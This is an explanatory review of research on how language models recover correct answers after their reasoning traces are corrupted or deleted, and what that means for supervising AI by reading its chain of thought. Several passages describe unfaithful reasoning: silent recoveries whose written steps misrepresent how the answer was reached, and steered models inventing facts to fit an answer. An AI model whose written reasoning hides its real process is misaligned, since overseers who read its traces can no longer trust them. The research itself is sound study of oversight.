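# How language models reach correct answers after their reasoning is corrupted or deleted

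## What recovery is and what could explain it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Many of these models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or a trace, before they answer a question. To find out what the trace contributes, researchers damage it by changing a number, inserting something unrelated or deleting a passage. The model often still answers correctly.

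Recovery means reaching the correct answer despite a corrupted or partly deleted reasoning trace. Corruption replaces part of the trace with something wrong, irrelevant or unreadable. Deletion removes part of it or hides it from the model's later steps. Recovery matters in practice because several research groups have proposed supervising AI systems by reading their traces. Jia and Mu (2026) argue in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that reading a trace is informative only if the trace shapes the answer.

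Traces became popular after Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few problems with step-by-step solutions before the question. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM 540B set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems. In two controls, models wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, or wrote the steps after the answer. Both times they did about as badly as with no steps at all, so the steps helped only when they had content and came before the answer. If the content matters that much, a wrong number in it ought to do harm, which makes recovery look odd.

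Those models wrote traces because the prompt showed them how, whereas a reasoning model writes them without being asked, often at a length of thousands of words. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) uses the term for models trained by reinforcement learning to write long traces, and for models trained to imitate the output of such a model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training rewards the good ones (typically those with a correct final answer) so that similar attempts become more likely.

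### How a model writes a trace and consults it

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in all the text so far, computes one new token, adds it to the end and starts over with the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where S₀ is the user's input, Sₖ is the text after k rounds, M is the model, and ⊕ means joining the new token to the end. They compare this to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board in between. Such a person can still solve the problem by leaving intermediate results on the board. The board need not show the whole calculation, though, since several sums may happen in the head before one word goes up.

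Reprocessing the entire text for every new token would be wasteful, so models keep a store of earlier work called the KV cache. Each layer of the model turns each token into three lists of numbers (vectors): a query, a key and a value. For the token at position i, the layer compares its query with the keys of all tokens up to that point, converts the matches into weights w that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values v:

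$$\sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j$$

If an earlier token has a large weight, its value strongly affects what the model computes next. This is how the model uses a number from one line of a trace in a calculation on the next line. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when new text arrives, so the program computes them once and stores them.

A token's cached vectors depend on the token itself and all the text before it. Levy and colleagues point out that the model could recompute everything in the cache from the text. That is true as long as the cache and text match. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where they no longer match. If someone removes a passage but keeps the cached vectors of the text after it, those vectors still reflect the removed passage, and the only exact remedy is to recompute everything after the cut.

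### A worked example

Take a small word problem. A shop has 14 boxes of 6 pens. Nine of the pens are broken, and 5 people share the rest equally. How many does each person get? A model's trace might run:

- 14 × 6 = 84
- 84 − 9 = 75
- 75 ÷ 5 = 15

Suppose an experimenter changes the 84 in the first line to 94, deletes the other two lines and lets the model continue from there. The model may write 94 − 9 = 85, then 85 ÷ 5 = 17. This is called follow-through, because the wrong answer follows from the planted number. An answer of 12 would also be wrong, but the 94 would not explain it. In an explicit correction, the model writes something like "Wait, 14 × 6 is 84" and goes on to reach 15. In a silent recovery, it reaches 15 without mentioning the 94.

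The distinction between explicit and silent recovery comes from *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024), which calls them "faithful" and "unfaithful" recovery. Silent recoveries can look strange. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) altered sums in the traces of GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In some continuations, the model added a step to cancel the planted error. With the pens, that would be something like 94 − 10 − 9 = 75. In others, it carried the error through its calculations and then gave the right answer anyway, as if it had written 85, then 17, then "so each person gets 15".

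The measured rate of silent recovery depends heavily on how continuations are labelled. Jia and Mu had a language model sort about 15,000 continuations that had not followed the planted error. The share it labelled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four differently worded sets of instructions. Two human readers using fixed definitions agreed on 97.4% of the labels in a sample of 500, so the distinction is usable, but automated percentages for it are still somewhat suspect. It is much easier to determine whether the model followed the error to a wrong answer.

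The experimenter can also delete the 84 instead of changing it, by removing the first line and everything after it. The model then has only the question to work from. If it writes 14 × 6 = 84 again and continues from there, that is re-derivation, which means working out a lost result again in new text.

### Four explanations

The model may not have needed the trace. Calculating (14 × 6 − 9) / 5 is easy enough that a current model can probably produce 15 immediately, in which case the 94 does no harm because the answer never depended on it. Researchers check for this by asking the question without a trace and recording the question-only accuracy.

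The model may also redo the calculation. The question still mentions 14 boxes and 6 pens, so the model has the numbers it needs to calculate 84 again. This requires writing more text, and a long problem could require a lot more.

A third way to recover is to use the remaining text, since traces repeat themselves. If an experimenter deletes only the first line of the finished pens trace, 84 still appears at the start of the second line and 15 at the end of the last one. A model that answers 15 may have copied it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) gives this redundancy as the reason models could often recover after an intervention on a single step, even an important one.

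Finally, the information may survive in the model's internal state, in vectors it computed while the lost text was still in view. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave models prompts containing a rule (cancel an order only if its status is pending) and a status. Li then changed the status by replacing only its cached vectors, but the models kept acting on the old status. They had already stored the conclusion in the vectors of later tokens, often punctuation marks and line breaks, and the vectors of the status accounted for less than 1% of the decision. However, when an 8-billion-parameter model first reasoned in writing, the same edit was enough to change its decision. The effect of surviving internal information can be large in long mathematical traces. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of 15 percentage points on a competition mathematics test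 when they removed this hidden channel.

This last explanation applies only when the model still uses vectors computed before the edit. If an experimenter runs the model on the edited trace from scratch, the model rebuilds the cache from the edited text, and the cache contains nothing from the original 84. The model might still work out 84 without writing it down, but it would have to start from the question, so this would count as question-only answering.

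The four explanations predict different things, at least on problems that are hard enough.

| Explanation | Accuracy after the damage | Length of the continuation | What the text says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from the question alone | About equal to question-only accuracy, however much of the trace is damaged | No longer than before, perhaps shorter | Goes to 15 without recalculating 84; may contradict the steps above it |
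| Re-derivation in new text | High if the model has room to write, even where question-only accuracy is low; drops if it must answer at once | Longer, roughly by the amount of lost work | Contains 14 × 6 = 84 again, with or without a remark about the error |
| Reading the answer off what remains | High while a correct copy of 75 or 15 survives; drops when all copies go | About the same, or very short | Repeats a surviving number |
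| Information kept in the internal state | High while the old cached vectors stay; drops when the model recomputes them from the edited text | About the same | Uses 84 or 75 although neither is visible or newly calculated |

The pens problem cannot distinguish the four routes, since a model could get 15 by any of them. A problem with low question-only accuracy is far more useful. Length is a weaker clue than it looks, because a model may use the extra text to check things that were never damaged. A model could also combine routes, for example by copying 75 from a surviving line and redoing only the division.

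### Memory use and scratchpad use

The question of what the written steps are for underlies all four explanations. In memory use, the model looks up a result it wrote earlier. For example, the subtraction in the pens trace takes its 84 from the line above, so if that line reads 94, the subtraction gives 85. In scratchpad use, the model works out a result by writing the steps when it needs them, and can do so again if the text is deleted. The same line can serve both purposes if the model works out a result there and looks it up later.

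Follow-through is therefore evidence of memory use, and re-derivation is evidence of scratchpad use. Copying 15 from a surviving line is also memory use, but of a different line. If the model could have answered correctly from the question alone, its correct answer is evidence of neither, because the trace may not have affected it.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested a closely related distinction in *Computation, Not Memory*. An AI agent had to move files without touching locked ones. Occasional messages reported that a file's lock had flipped without giving its new state, so the agent had to work out the current state from the history, which stayed in view throughout. Mouseli and Moayedi separately varied whether the agent reasoned before each action and whether its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt.

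When the model Qwen3-8B did not reason, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked file. Fresh reasoning at each step cut this rate by 20.9 percentage points, even though the experimenters removed each piece of reasoning before the next step. Keeping the earlier reasoning as well cut it by a further 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Old notes could even mislead the agent when it did not reason afresh. In 75 cases where a note correctly recorded a file as unlocked and a later message changed it to locked, the agent moved the file 31 times with its notes in view and 10 times without them.

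This favours scratchpad use, within limits. When the episodes were twice as long, keeping the old reasoning cut the error rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. The agent could also always reread the full record of events, much as a model with the pens problem can always reread the question. The experiment did not test results that take a lot of work to derive again, where looking them up would help much more.

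Many authors use "scratchpad" for any trace, and some use it for the opposite of scratchpad use as defined above. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the scratchpad as a "persistent working memory" in which models store earlier results and reuse them. Kang and colleagues apply the word to traces in which each step depends on the ones before it. Both descriptions fit memory use. Levy and colleagues object to the metaphor altogether, arguing that people use a scratchpad to supplement a memory they already have, whereas a model can carry information from one round to the next only through the tokens.

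### Carrying on, or answering at once

Experiments on recovery follow two main designs. In one, the model continues writing after its reasoning is damaged. Von Recum and colleagues cut a reasoning model's own trace at one of five points, altered the text there and had the model resume. The alterations included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and random characters amounting to a third of the step. All four explanations remain possible in principle, although cutting the trace removes any later copies of the answer.

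In the other design, the model must answer immediately from a finished trace. The step from trace to answer is called the readout. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) closed the trace early and asked for the answer right away, to find the shortest opening portion that was enough. It also deleted single steps from complete traces. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) paired damaged steps with a correct or incorrect answer line at the end. If the reply contains only the answer, the model cannot re-derive it in new text, but it can very easily copy it from the trace. For example, if a finished pens trace has 94 in its first line and 15 in its last, and the model replies 15, we learn little about the role of the first line because the model may have copied the last.

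Jia and Mu take the opposite view. They prefer continuation because they think that asking for the answer in a separate turn lets the model work it out again from the question, while continuation does not. A separate turn does allow this if it leaves room for more reasoning, but continuation probably allows it too. In their own example of a correction, the model writes that "the problem says 3, not 7", so it was still using the question during the continuation, and nothing prevented it from redoing the sum.

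Either way, the experimenter has to see the trace, change it and return it to the model mid-task. Experiments on the cache also require access to the stored vectors. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The nine that von Recum and colleagues tested range from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. In 2024 Yee and colleagues could still edit the reasoning steps of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, because those models wrote them as ordinary output. Researchers interviewed by Quanta accepted that negative findings about smaller open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones.

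## Can the model answer from the question alone?

Recovery on a problem as easy as the one about the pens is uninformative, because a model can probably solve it without a trace. An experimenter who wants to learn something from recovery first has to show that the intact trace was helping:

$$G = A_{\text{trace}} - A_{\text{question}}$$

A_trace is the model's accuracy with its intact trace, A_question is its accuracy with the question alone, and G is the gain from the trace. G has to exceed zero by more than chance in the choice of problems could produce.

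Suppose models A and B each get 100 problems right with intact traces, and 95 of them right after an experimenter damages every trace. Both have a recovery rate of 95%, but with no trace at all, model A gets 94 of the problems right and model B gets 20. Model A's recovery rate therefore means very little, since it would have scored 94% without a trace. Intact traces added six correct answers for model A and 80 for model B, and the damage removed five in each case. On at least 75 problems, model B must have reached the answer in a way that it couldn't from the question alone.

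Both accuracies have to be measured on the same problems. Researchers often damage only traces that led to a correct answer, which tend to come from easier problems, so question-only accuracy on the whole benchmark will usually be too low for the comparison. G also measures only the net effect of the traces, so if they fix ten answers and spoil ten others, G is zero.

### Getting a model to answer without reasoning

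Asking for the answer alone is a poor way to measure question-only accuracy, because many models reason in writing anyway. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) looked at 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them, nothing prevented the model from writing out its reasoning.

They then compared two kinds of direct answer in 29 open-weight models. For a requested answer, they asked the model to give only its final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and let the model add at most 16 tokens, which leaves no room for working. On GSM8K, a third of requested answers were longer than 16 tokens even when the model was told not to show any working "under any circumstances". Some long answers only restated the question, but under the study's usual wording, about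 two thirds of those on math problems contained reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, long requested answers were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% for answers after a full trace.

The difference can be large for strong models. Ariel and colleagues ran Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on MATH-500 with its reasoning mode off. A trace raised its score by 2.7 percentage points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. The model had given long answers to 79% of the questions it was asked to answer directly.

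During the supposedly trace-free test, Qwen4-Max was working the answer out in new text, which is re-derivation. An experimenter with only the requested answers would miss this, conclude that the model hardly needs its trace on these problems, and wrongly attribute its recoveries to question-only answering. Forced answers are therefore the better control here, although Ariel and colleagues warn that starting a model's reply and cutting it short can itself change how some models answer. The control is also becoming harder to run because, according to the same study, the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept a request with reasoning switched off.

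### Truncation, mistakes, paraphrase and filler

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues interfered with the reasoning traces of a 175-billion-parameter assistant model in four ways. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections, and its traces averaged about four sentences.

In the simplest interference, truncation, the researchers cut each trace after every sentence in turn, asked the model for its answer immediately, and checked whether it matched the answer the model gave after the complete trace. The last column below gives a score that is 0 if cutting never changed the answer and higher the more often it did.

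| Questions | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Effect of cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 |
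| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

On ARC Easy, this model would appear to recover from almost any damage to its reasoning. AQuA is the only one of the eight datasets where the trace made a big difference to accuracy, and there the complete trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. LogiQA's traces changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so the model would seem to have ignored them if we looked only at G. When G is low, correct answers after damage are uninformative, but the trace may still have influenced the model's answers.

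In another test, Lanham and colleagues had a second model rewrite one sentence of the trace to contain a mistake, then let the original model continue from there. One AQuA question says that 30% of a population own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four, and asks what share of the population own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, even though 7.2% was closer. Ranking the eight collections by how many answers changed gives the same order for planted mistakes as for truncation, except for one small swap. This is what we would expect if the model ignores a trace mainly when it can answer without it.

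The other two tests dealt with less obvious ways a trace might help. The wording of a trace might carry hidden information, so Lanham and colleagues had another model paraphrase the start of the trace without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same. A trace might also help just by giving the model more tokens over which to calculate, whatever the tokens are, so they replaced it with a row of dots as long as the longest trace the model had written for the question. The dots didn't improve accuracy, as Wei and colleagues had also found, and on some collections accuracy dropped slightly.

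They also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight collections, writing a trace changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. To check whether this was peculiar to those questions, they repeated the comparison on addition problems with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Answers with and without a trace agreed more often for larger models and shorter sums. Whether a problem makes a good test therefore depends on how hard it is for the model being tested, and a problem that worked well in 2023 may be useless for a newer model.

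### Supplying the trace a tenth at a time

The traces in those experiments were a few sentences long, and the model had no special training in writing them. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) ran a similar truncation test on reasoning models in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. They used three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and two GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The questions came from GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions with four options each) and MMLU-Pro (about 12,000 questions with up to ten). They gave each model the first 10% of its own trace, then the first 20%, and so on. Each time, they closed the reasoning and let the model write a single token, the letter of its answer.

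With no trace, the five models scored 30.8–42.3% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25%, and their scores rose to 49.0–73.1% with the complete trace. On MMLU-Pro, they scored 40.4–50.4% with no trace and 61.1–79.4% with the complete trace. G is therefore well above zero for all five models on both benchmarks, so recovery on these questions would be informative.

To find out what about the trace was helping, Ballon and colleagues replaced it with other text of the same length.

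| Text in place of the trace | Change in accuracy compared with no trace |
|---|---|
| The model's own complete trace | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 points |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |
| A trace for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |

The length of a trace alone has almost no effect on accuracy, and most of the improvement comes from its content. The shuffled trace probably helps a little because it still contains the right words and numbers, possibly including the answer. The last row shows that a coherent but irrelevant trace can leave a model with a lower score than no trace at all, so question-only accuracy is not a floor in corruption experiments.

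Accuracy rose throughout the trace, and fastest in the last 40%. The models may have solved the problems late, or they may have copied the answer, which a trace is more likely to state near the end. The test can't distinguish these explanations, so *The Last Word Often Wins* changed the final answer line independently of the steps. Formatting can also affect accuracy. Qwen3-8B got markedly worse when it received the last tenth of its trace, because 27% of its traces contained a typeset answer box that pushed it towards option A.

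Ballon and colleagues also took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to a second, usually stronger model. With the first fifth of such a trace, the second model got 20.8–34.1% of the GPQA questions right if it had to answer at once, and 42.9–68.1% if it could continue reasoning first. With the first four fifths, the ranges were 16.4–24.6% and 25.5–50.3%. The second model could no doubt have answered some of these questions with no trace, but that can't explain why it did better when it continued reasoning. The question and the partial trace were the same in both cases, so the extra correct answers came from the new text.

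### How hard a problem can current models solve without a trace?

A model processes each token through a fixed number of layers. A calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer, so a long enough chain of dependent steps needs more layers than the model has. The model can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result, because it can then start the next step from its first layer. Question-only accuracy should therefore fall as the number of dependent steps grows, even when each step is trivial.

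In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the models gave a person's correct year of birth 99.1–100% of the time when one step was enough. When they first had to work out who the person was, without writing the name down, most did little better than guessing. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, got about half of these questions right, and they lost most of their advantage when 500 tokens of background text came with the question.

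Commercial models are larger and do far better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of 907 mostly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately. The problems were chosen because the model was unlikely to have seen their answers in training. With room to reason it solved 91%, so G was about 46 points. When the prompt repeated the problem five times, the model solved about half of the problems that, by its own estimate, would take a good high-school competitor three to four minutes. Those problems are much harder than the pens problem and harder than most of GSM8K. On better-known competition problems, it answered 80–90% correctly with no trace, and its accuracy was unrelated to their difficulty, probably because it had memorised many of the answers. Question-only accuracy in a recovery experiment that uses famous problems can therefore be high without any calculation.

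Filler has also started to improve models' answers. Having Opus 4.5 read the numbers from 1 to 300 before answering raised its score on the 907 problems from 45% to 51%, and dots or meaningless Latin did about as well. Anthropic reports a similar but limited benefit in its risk assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, the model can use the extra tokens to do several things in parallel but not in sequence, because no filler token passes a written result to the next. Anthropic also estimates how long a math problem, measured in human working time, Mythos Preview can solve half the time. It says this length is "much higher" with a trace than without one, but does not give the figures.

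For recent models, replacing a trace with gibberish can therefore have a different effect from deleting it. If a model given random characters in place of a long trace still scores slightly above its question-only accuracy, it may just have used the extra tokens for computation. A stricter control would give the model filler as long as the damaged trace, much as Ballon and colleagues did with random tokens.

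### Looking for the answer inside the model

Question-only accuracy shows what a model can do when it must answer without writing a trace. A model that is about to write a trace might not solve the problem beforehand, even if it could. Researchers check whether it does with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers trained to read one piece of information, such as the value of a variable, from the model's internal vectors. If a probe can read the answer before the trace begins, the model has at least computed something closely related to it.

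Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested this with small single-digit puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". They trained a separate probe for each token position and layer to read the variables' values. While Qwen2.5-7B was reading the puzzle, the best probe for B, which takes one addition, was right 50.5% of the time. The best probe for A, which takes two, was right 17.9% of the time, not far above the 10% expected from random guessing. Once the model began writing its reasoning, the probes could read both values almost perfectly, typically a few tokens before the model wrote them down. The other eight models tested, with up to 34 billion parameters, behaved similarly. In puzzles with an extra variable that didn't affect the answer, no probe read its value correctly more than 44% of the time, so the model apparently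 did not compute it.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Kudo and colleagues also ran the model on two puzzles and copied some of its internal vectors from one run into the other. If the answer changes to that of the other puzzle, the copied vectors affect the answer. Copying vectors from the trace often changed the answer in this way, but copying vectors from the question rarely did. Each step depended mainly on the most recent line that stated the value it needed.

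The evidence is good that these models solved these puzzles while writing, but there are two reasons for caution. The written trace stayed the same during these interventions, so "1 + 5" was already in the text when the model answered, and the model didn't need to go back to the question. Also, a linear probe misses anything the model stores in a more complicated form.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, got what looks like the opposite result. They gave yes-or-no questions to five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and used a probe to predict each model's final answer from its internal vectors at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", just before the trace. The probe compared these vectors with the average for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and the average for those it answered "no". They scored the probe by AUC, the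 probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). AUC was at least 0.988 in all five models when the question was whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima with an iPhone, and at least 0.993 when the question was whether a social act was acceptable.

On logical deduction, such as working out the order of three books on a shelf, AUC was only 0.688 to 0.878. Traces also helped most on this task. A trace raised Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6% on deduction, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. Kudo and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of this work, pointed out that someone who knows when the iPhone appeared has no steps to work through. The two studies are therefore compatible, since models have an answer early when they only need to recognize it but have to work it out when one step depends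 on another.

### An early answer may go unused

Cox and colleagues also found signs that the early answer affects the final one. They added the difference between the "yes" and "no" averages to the model's vectors while it wrote. This often reversed the final answer, and did so more often than a random change of the same size. In some of the resulting traces, the model made up facts to fit the answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the steps were correct but the conclusion contradicted them, as in some silent recoveries. However, they kept adding the difference up to and including the final answer, so part of the effect may have come from pushing the model towards the word "yes" or "no" at the end rather than from changing an earlier commitment.

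GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tried, gave different results. A probe could still read its answer to the anachronism questions before the trace, with an AUC above 0.9, but pushing its vectors along the probe's direction hardly changed its answers. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes such models depend more on what they write. This is a guess based on one model, and a different way of intervening might have worked. The result does show that a probe can read an answer from a model's vectors without having found what determines its output. The vectors might hold a preliminary answer that the model later checks, or a feature of the question that correlates with "yes" but doesn't influence the decision.

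A misleading trace can make a model change an answer it would have given without any trace. In a separate test, Cox and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly and replaced the trace with three dots. For 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the answer changed at most 20% of the time. They then replaced the trace with one that GPT-5 had edited slightly to imply the opposite answer without stating it. On the anachronism questions, where the models needed a trace least, the models changed 52–78% of their answers. Gemma 2 9B changed 2% of its answers with the dots and 70% with the false reasoning.

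A model that often answers correctly from the question alone can therefore recover when its reasoning is corrupted or deleted, but it may not. If it follows through on a corrupted trace instead, that shows the trace influenced its answer but doesn't show that the model needed it.

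## One wrong step in a short worked solution

The simplest way to test what a written step contributes is to change one number in a worked solution a few lines long, delete everything after it and let the model finish. In the experiments described here, the model reads the altered text from scratch, so information kept in its internal state can't explain how it recovers the correct answer.

Leo Gao ran an early version of this test in 2023 with GPT-4 on GSM8K. He picked a random number in a correct solution, raised or lowered it by up to 3, and had GPT-4 write a new ending. GPT-4 still reached the correct answer 68% of the time. The rate was 65% on problems it got wrong when it had to answer immediately, so its ability to answer directly from the question explains little of this recovery. However, GPT-4 could still see the question and was writing new text, so it could have redone the altered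 calculation.

Gao also tried to measure how much each number in a solution depends on the earlier ones. Altering the earlier numbers one at a time can miss a dependence. For example, if a model uses the majority value among three copies of a number, changing any one copy has no effect. Gao therefore blanked out numbers in different combinations and averaged each number's effect across them. This average, called a Shapley value, would give each of the three copies a third of the credit. In the one solution Gao compared across models, the credit was more spread out for GPT-4 than for two older models.

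### Sorting recoveries by hand

Yee and colleagues used Gao's procedure to study how models recovered from errors. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B four sets of word problems (MultiArith, ASDiv, SVAMP and GSM8K) and sampled 300 correct solutions for each model on each set. They checked by hand that each altered number mattered to the answer. Otherwise, a model could have been counted as recovering from an error when, for example, only a step number had changed.

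Three students then read the continuations and sorted the recoveries into five groups. If the altered line of the pens problem reads 14 × 6 = 94, the groups would look something like this:

| What the model writes next | Label |
|---|---|
| "Sorry, that should be 84", then 84 − 9 = 75 | Faithful |
| 14 × 6 = 84, without comment | Faithful |
| The correct value, 84, without comment or calculation | Faithful |
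| Something incoherent, then correct values | Unfaithful |
| 94 − 9 = 75, with no sign of where the 75 came from | Unfaithful |

"Faithful" therefore covers more than explicit correction, since the model never mentions the error in two of the three faithful groups. The published totals combine all three groups, so a faithful rate of 51% means that at most 51% of the continuations explicitly corrected the error.

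### Large errors and noisy text

In their first experiment, Yee and colleagues added either 1 or 101 to the chosen number. They expected a model to notice the larger error more easily, as most people would if 14 boxes of 6 pens came to 185. All three models did recover more often from the larger error, on all four sets of problems. These are the results for GSM8K, as percentages of all continuations:

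| Model | Error | Recovered | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 79 | 51 | 28 |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 98 | 81 | 17 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 68 | 3 | 65 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 90 | 2 | 88 |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 32 | 3 | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 79 | 7 | 72 |

With the larger error, GPT-4 made more faithful recoveries and fewer unfaithful ones. Claude made many more unfaithful recoveries and slightly fewer faithful ones, and Llama made more of both. GPT-4 and Claude recovered about equally often overall but wrote very different text, so a model's rate of silent recovery is a poor guide to how often it recovers from errors.

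The second experiment tested whether models recover more when they have reason to expect mistakes. The researchers replaced ten random non-digit characters in the text before the error. This increased recovery in all three models. Claude's recovery rate rose from 62–70% to 98.5–100%, depending on the problem set, and almost all of these recoveries were unfaithful. The students would have labelled a recovery faithful if Claude had written the solution out again, so it apparently didn't do that. GPT-4's additional recoveries were faithful.

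Instead of adding noise, the researchers also tried telling the model to be "careful to notice and fix any mistakes". On GSM8K, this raised Claude's faithful recovery rate from 3% to 16%, but its overall recovery rate only from 70% to 77%. Much of the change was therefore in what Claude wrote when it recovered. Llama's overall recovery rate did not detectably change.

### Where the correct value can still be found

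The third experiment, on GPT-4 only, varied how much evidence the text gave for the correct value. A copying error changes a number that already appears correctly in the question or an earlier step. In one example, the question gives a yield of 5 tons of grapes per acre, and the altered solution gives 7. GPT-4 continued with "10 acres * 5 tons/acre" and got the right answer. A calculation error changes a result where it first appears, so the text contains no correct copy. A propagated error changes a result in two places, so the wrong value appears to be confirmed.

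The table shows the percentage of continuations in which GPT-4 recovered, with the unfaithful recoveries in brackets.

| Problems | Copying error | Calculation error | Propagated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 99 (27) | 78 (9) | 33 (7) |
| ASDiv | 97 (31) | 74 (23) | 53 (36) |
| SVAMP | 98 (30) | 77 (21) | 54 (41) |
| GSM8K | 95 (37) | 79 (27) | 26 (14) |

GPT-4 almost always recovered when a correct copy of the result remained, which fits the explanation that models copy results from the surviving text. Without a correct copy, it still recovered about three quarters of the time, so it must have recomputed many results, in writing or internally. Recovery fell sharply when the wrong value appeared twice, which is consistent with the model looking up earlier results and giving more weight to repeated values.

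In one continuation, GPT-4 used a planted wrong number in one line and ignored it in the next. Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The researchers changed Samantha's $125 to $123 in two places. GPT-4 calculated Daisy's share from the wrong number and got $173. In the final sum, it used the correct $125 for Samantha, without comment, but kept Daisy's $173, so the total came to $398 instead of $400.

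Unfaithful recoveries, by contrast, became rarer on MultiArith and GSM8K when the error appeared twice, but more common on ASDiv and SVAMP. Many ASDiv and SVAMP problems need only one calculation, so GPT-4 could probably answer them from the question alone, even when the solution was wrong. That would explain why repeating the error did so little to prevent unfaithful recoveries on those datasets.

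### Do two kinds of recovery need two mechanisms?

Yee and colleagues conclude that faithful and unfaithful recoveries have distinct mechanisms. They borrow the idea of a dissociation from neuropsychology. If an injury impairs one ability and spares another, the two probably depend on different processes. Similarly, if larger errors in the text make one kind of recovery more common and the other rarer, the same mechanism presumably doesn't produce both.

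One problem with this argument is that the two rates aren't independent, because a continuation can't be both faithful and unfaithful. GPT-4 recovered from 98% of the large errors on GSM8K, and 81% of continuations were labelled faithful, so at most 17% could be unfaithful. Some of the opposite movement therefore results from how the rates are measured.

A single mechanism could also produce GPT-4's pattern. Suppose a model always recalculates the correct value internally but comments on the error only if the discrepancy is large. An error of 101 would then produce many comments and an error of 1 would produce few, even though the model recovered the same way both times. The results show that whether a model recovers and what it writes about the error can vary separately, which is a weaker claim than that models have two modes of reasoning.

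Larger errors increased both kinds of recovery in Llama, and GPT-4 made more of both kinds after copying errors than after calculation errors. These results are exceptions to another claim in the paper's discussion, that whatever increased one kind of recovery decreased the other. The researchers repeated their analysis with a narrower definition of "unfaithful" that excluded incoherent text. Most of the results held, but they could no longer detect a difference between the effects of noise on GPT-4's faithful and unfaithful recoveries.

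### Is a silent recovery unfaithful?

The answer depends on what "faithful" means. Yee and colleagues call reasoning faithful if it gives a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion. By that standard, 94 − 9 = 75 is unfaithful whatever happened inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) uses a more common definition, that the written steps should correspond to the process that produced the answer. Under this definition, a silent recovery could be any of three things.

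The model might redo 14 × 6 = 84 in writing and carry on without mentioning the 94, in which case all of the necessary work is on the page. It might instead treat the 94 as a typo and continue as if it were 84. The text would then describe the model's reasoning accurately if that one number were corrected. Finally, the model might have had the answer, 15, from the start. The steps would then misrepresent how it got there even if every number in them were right.

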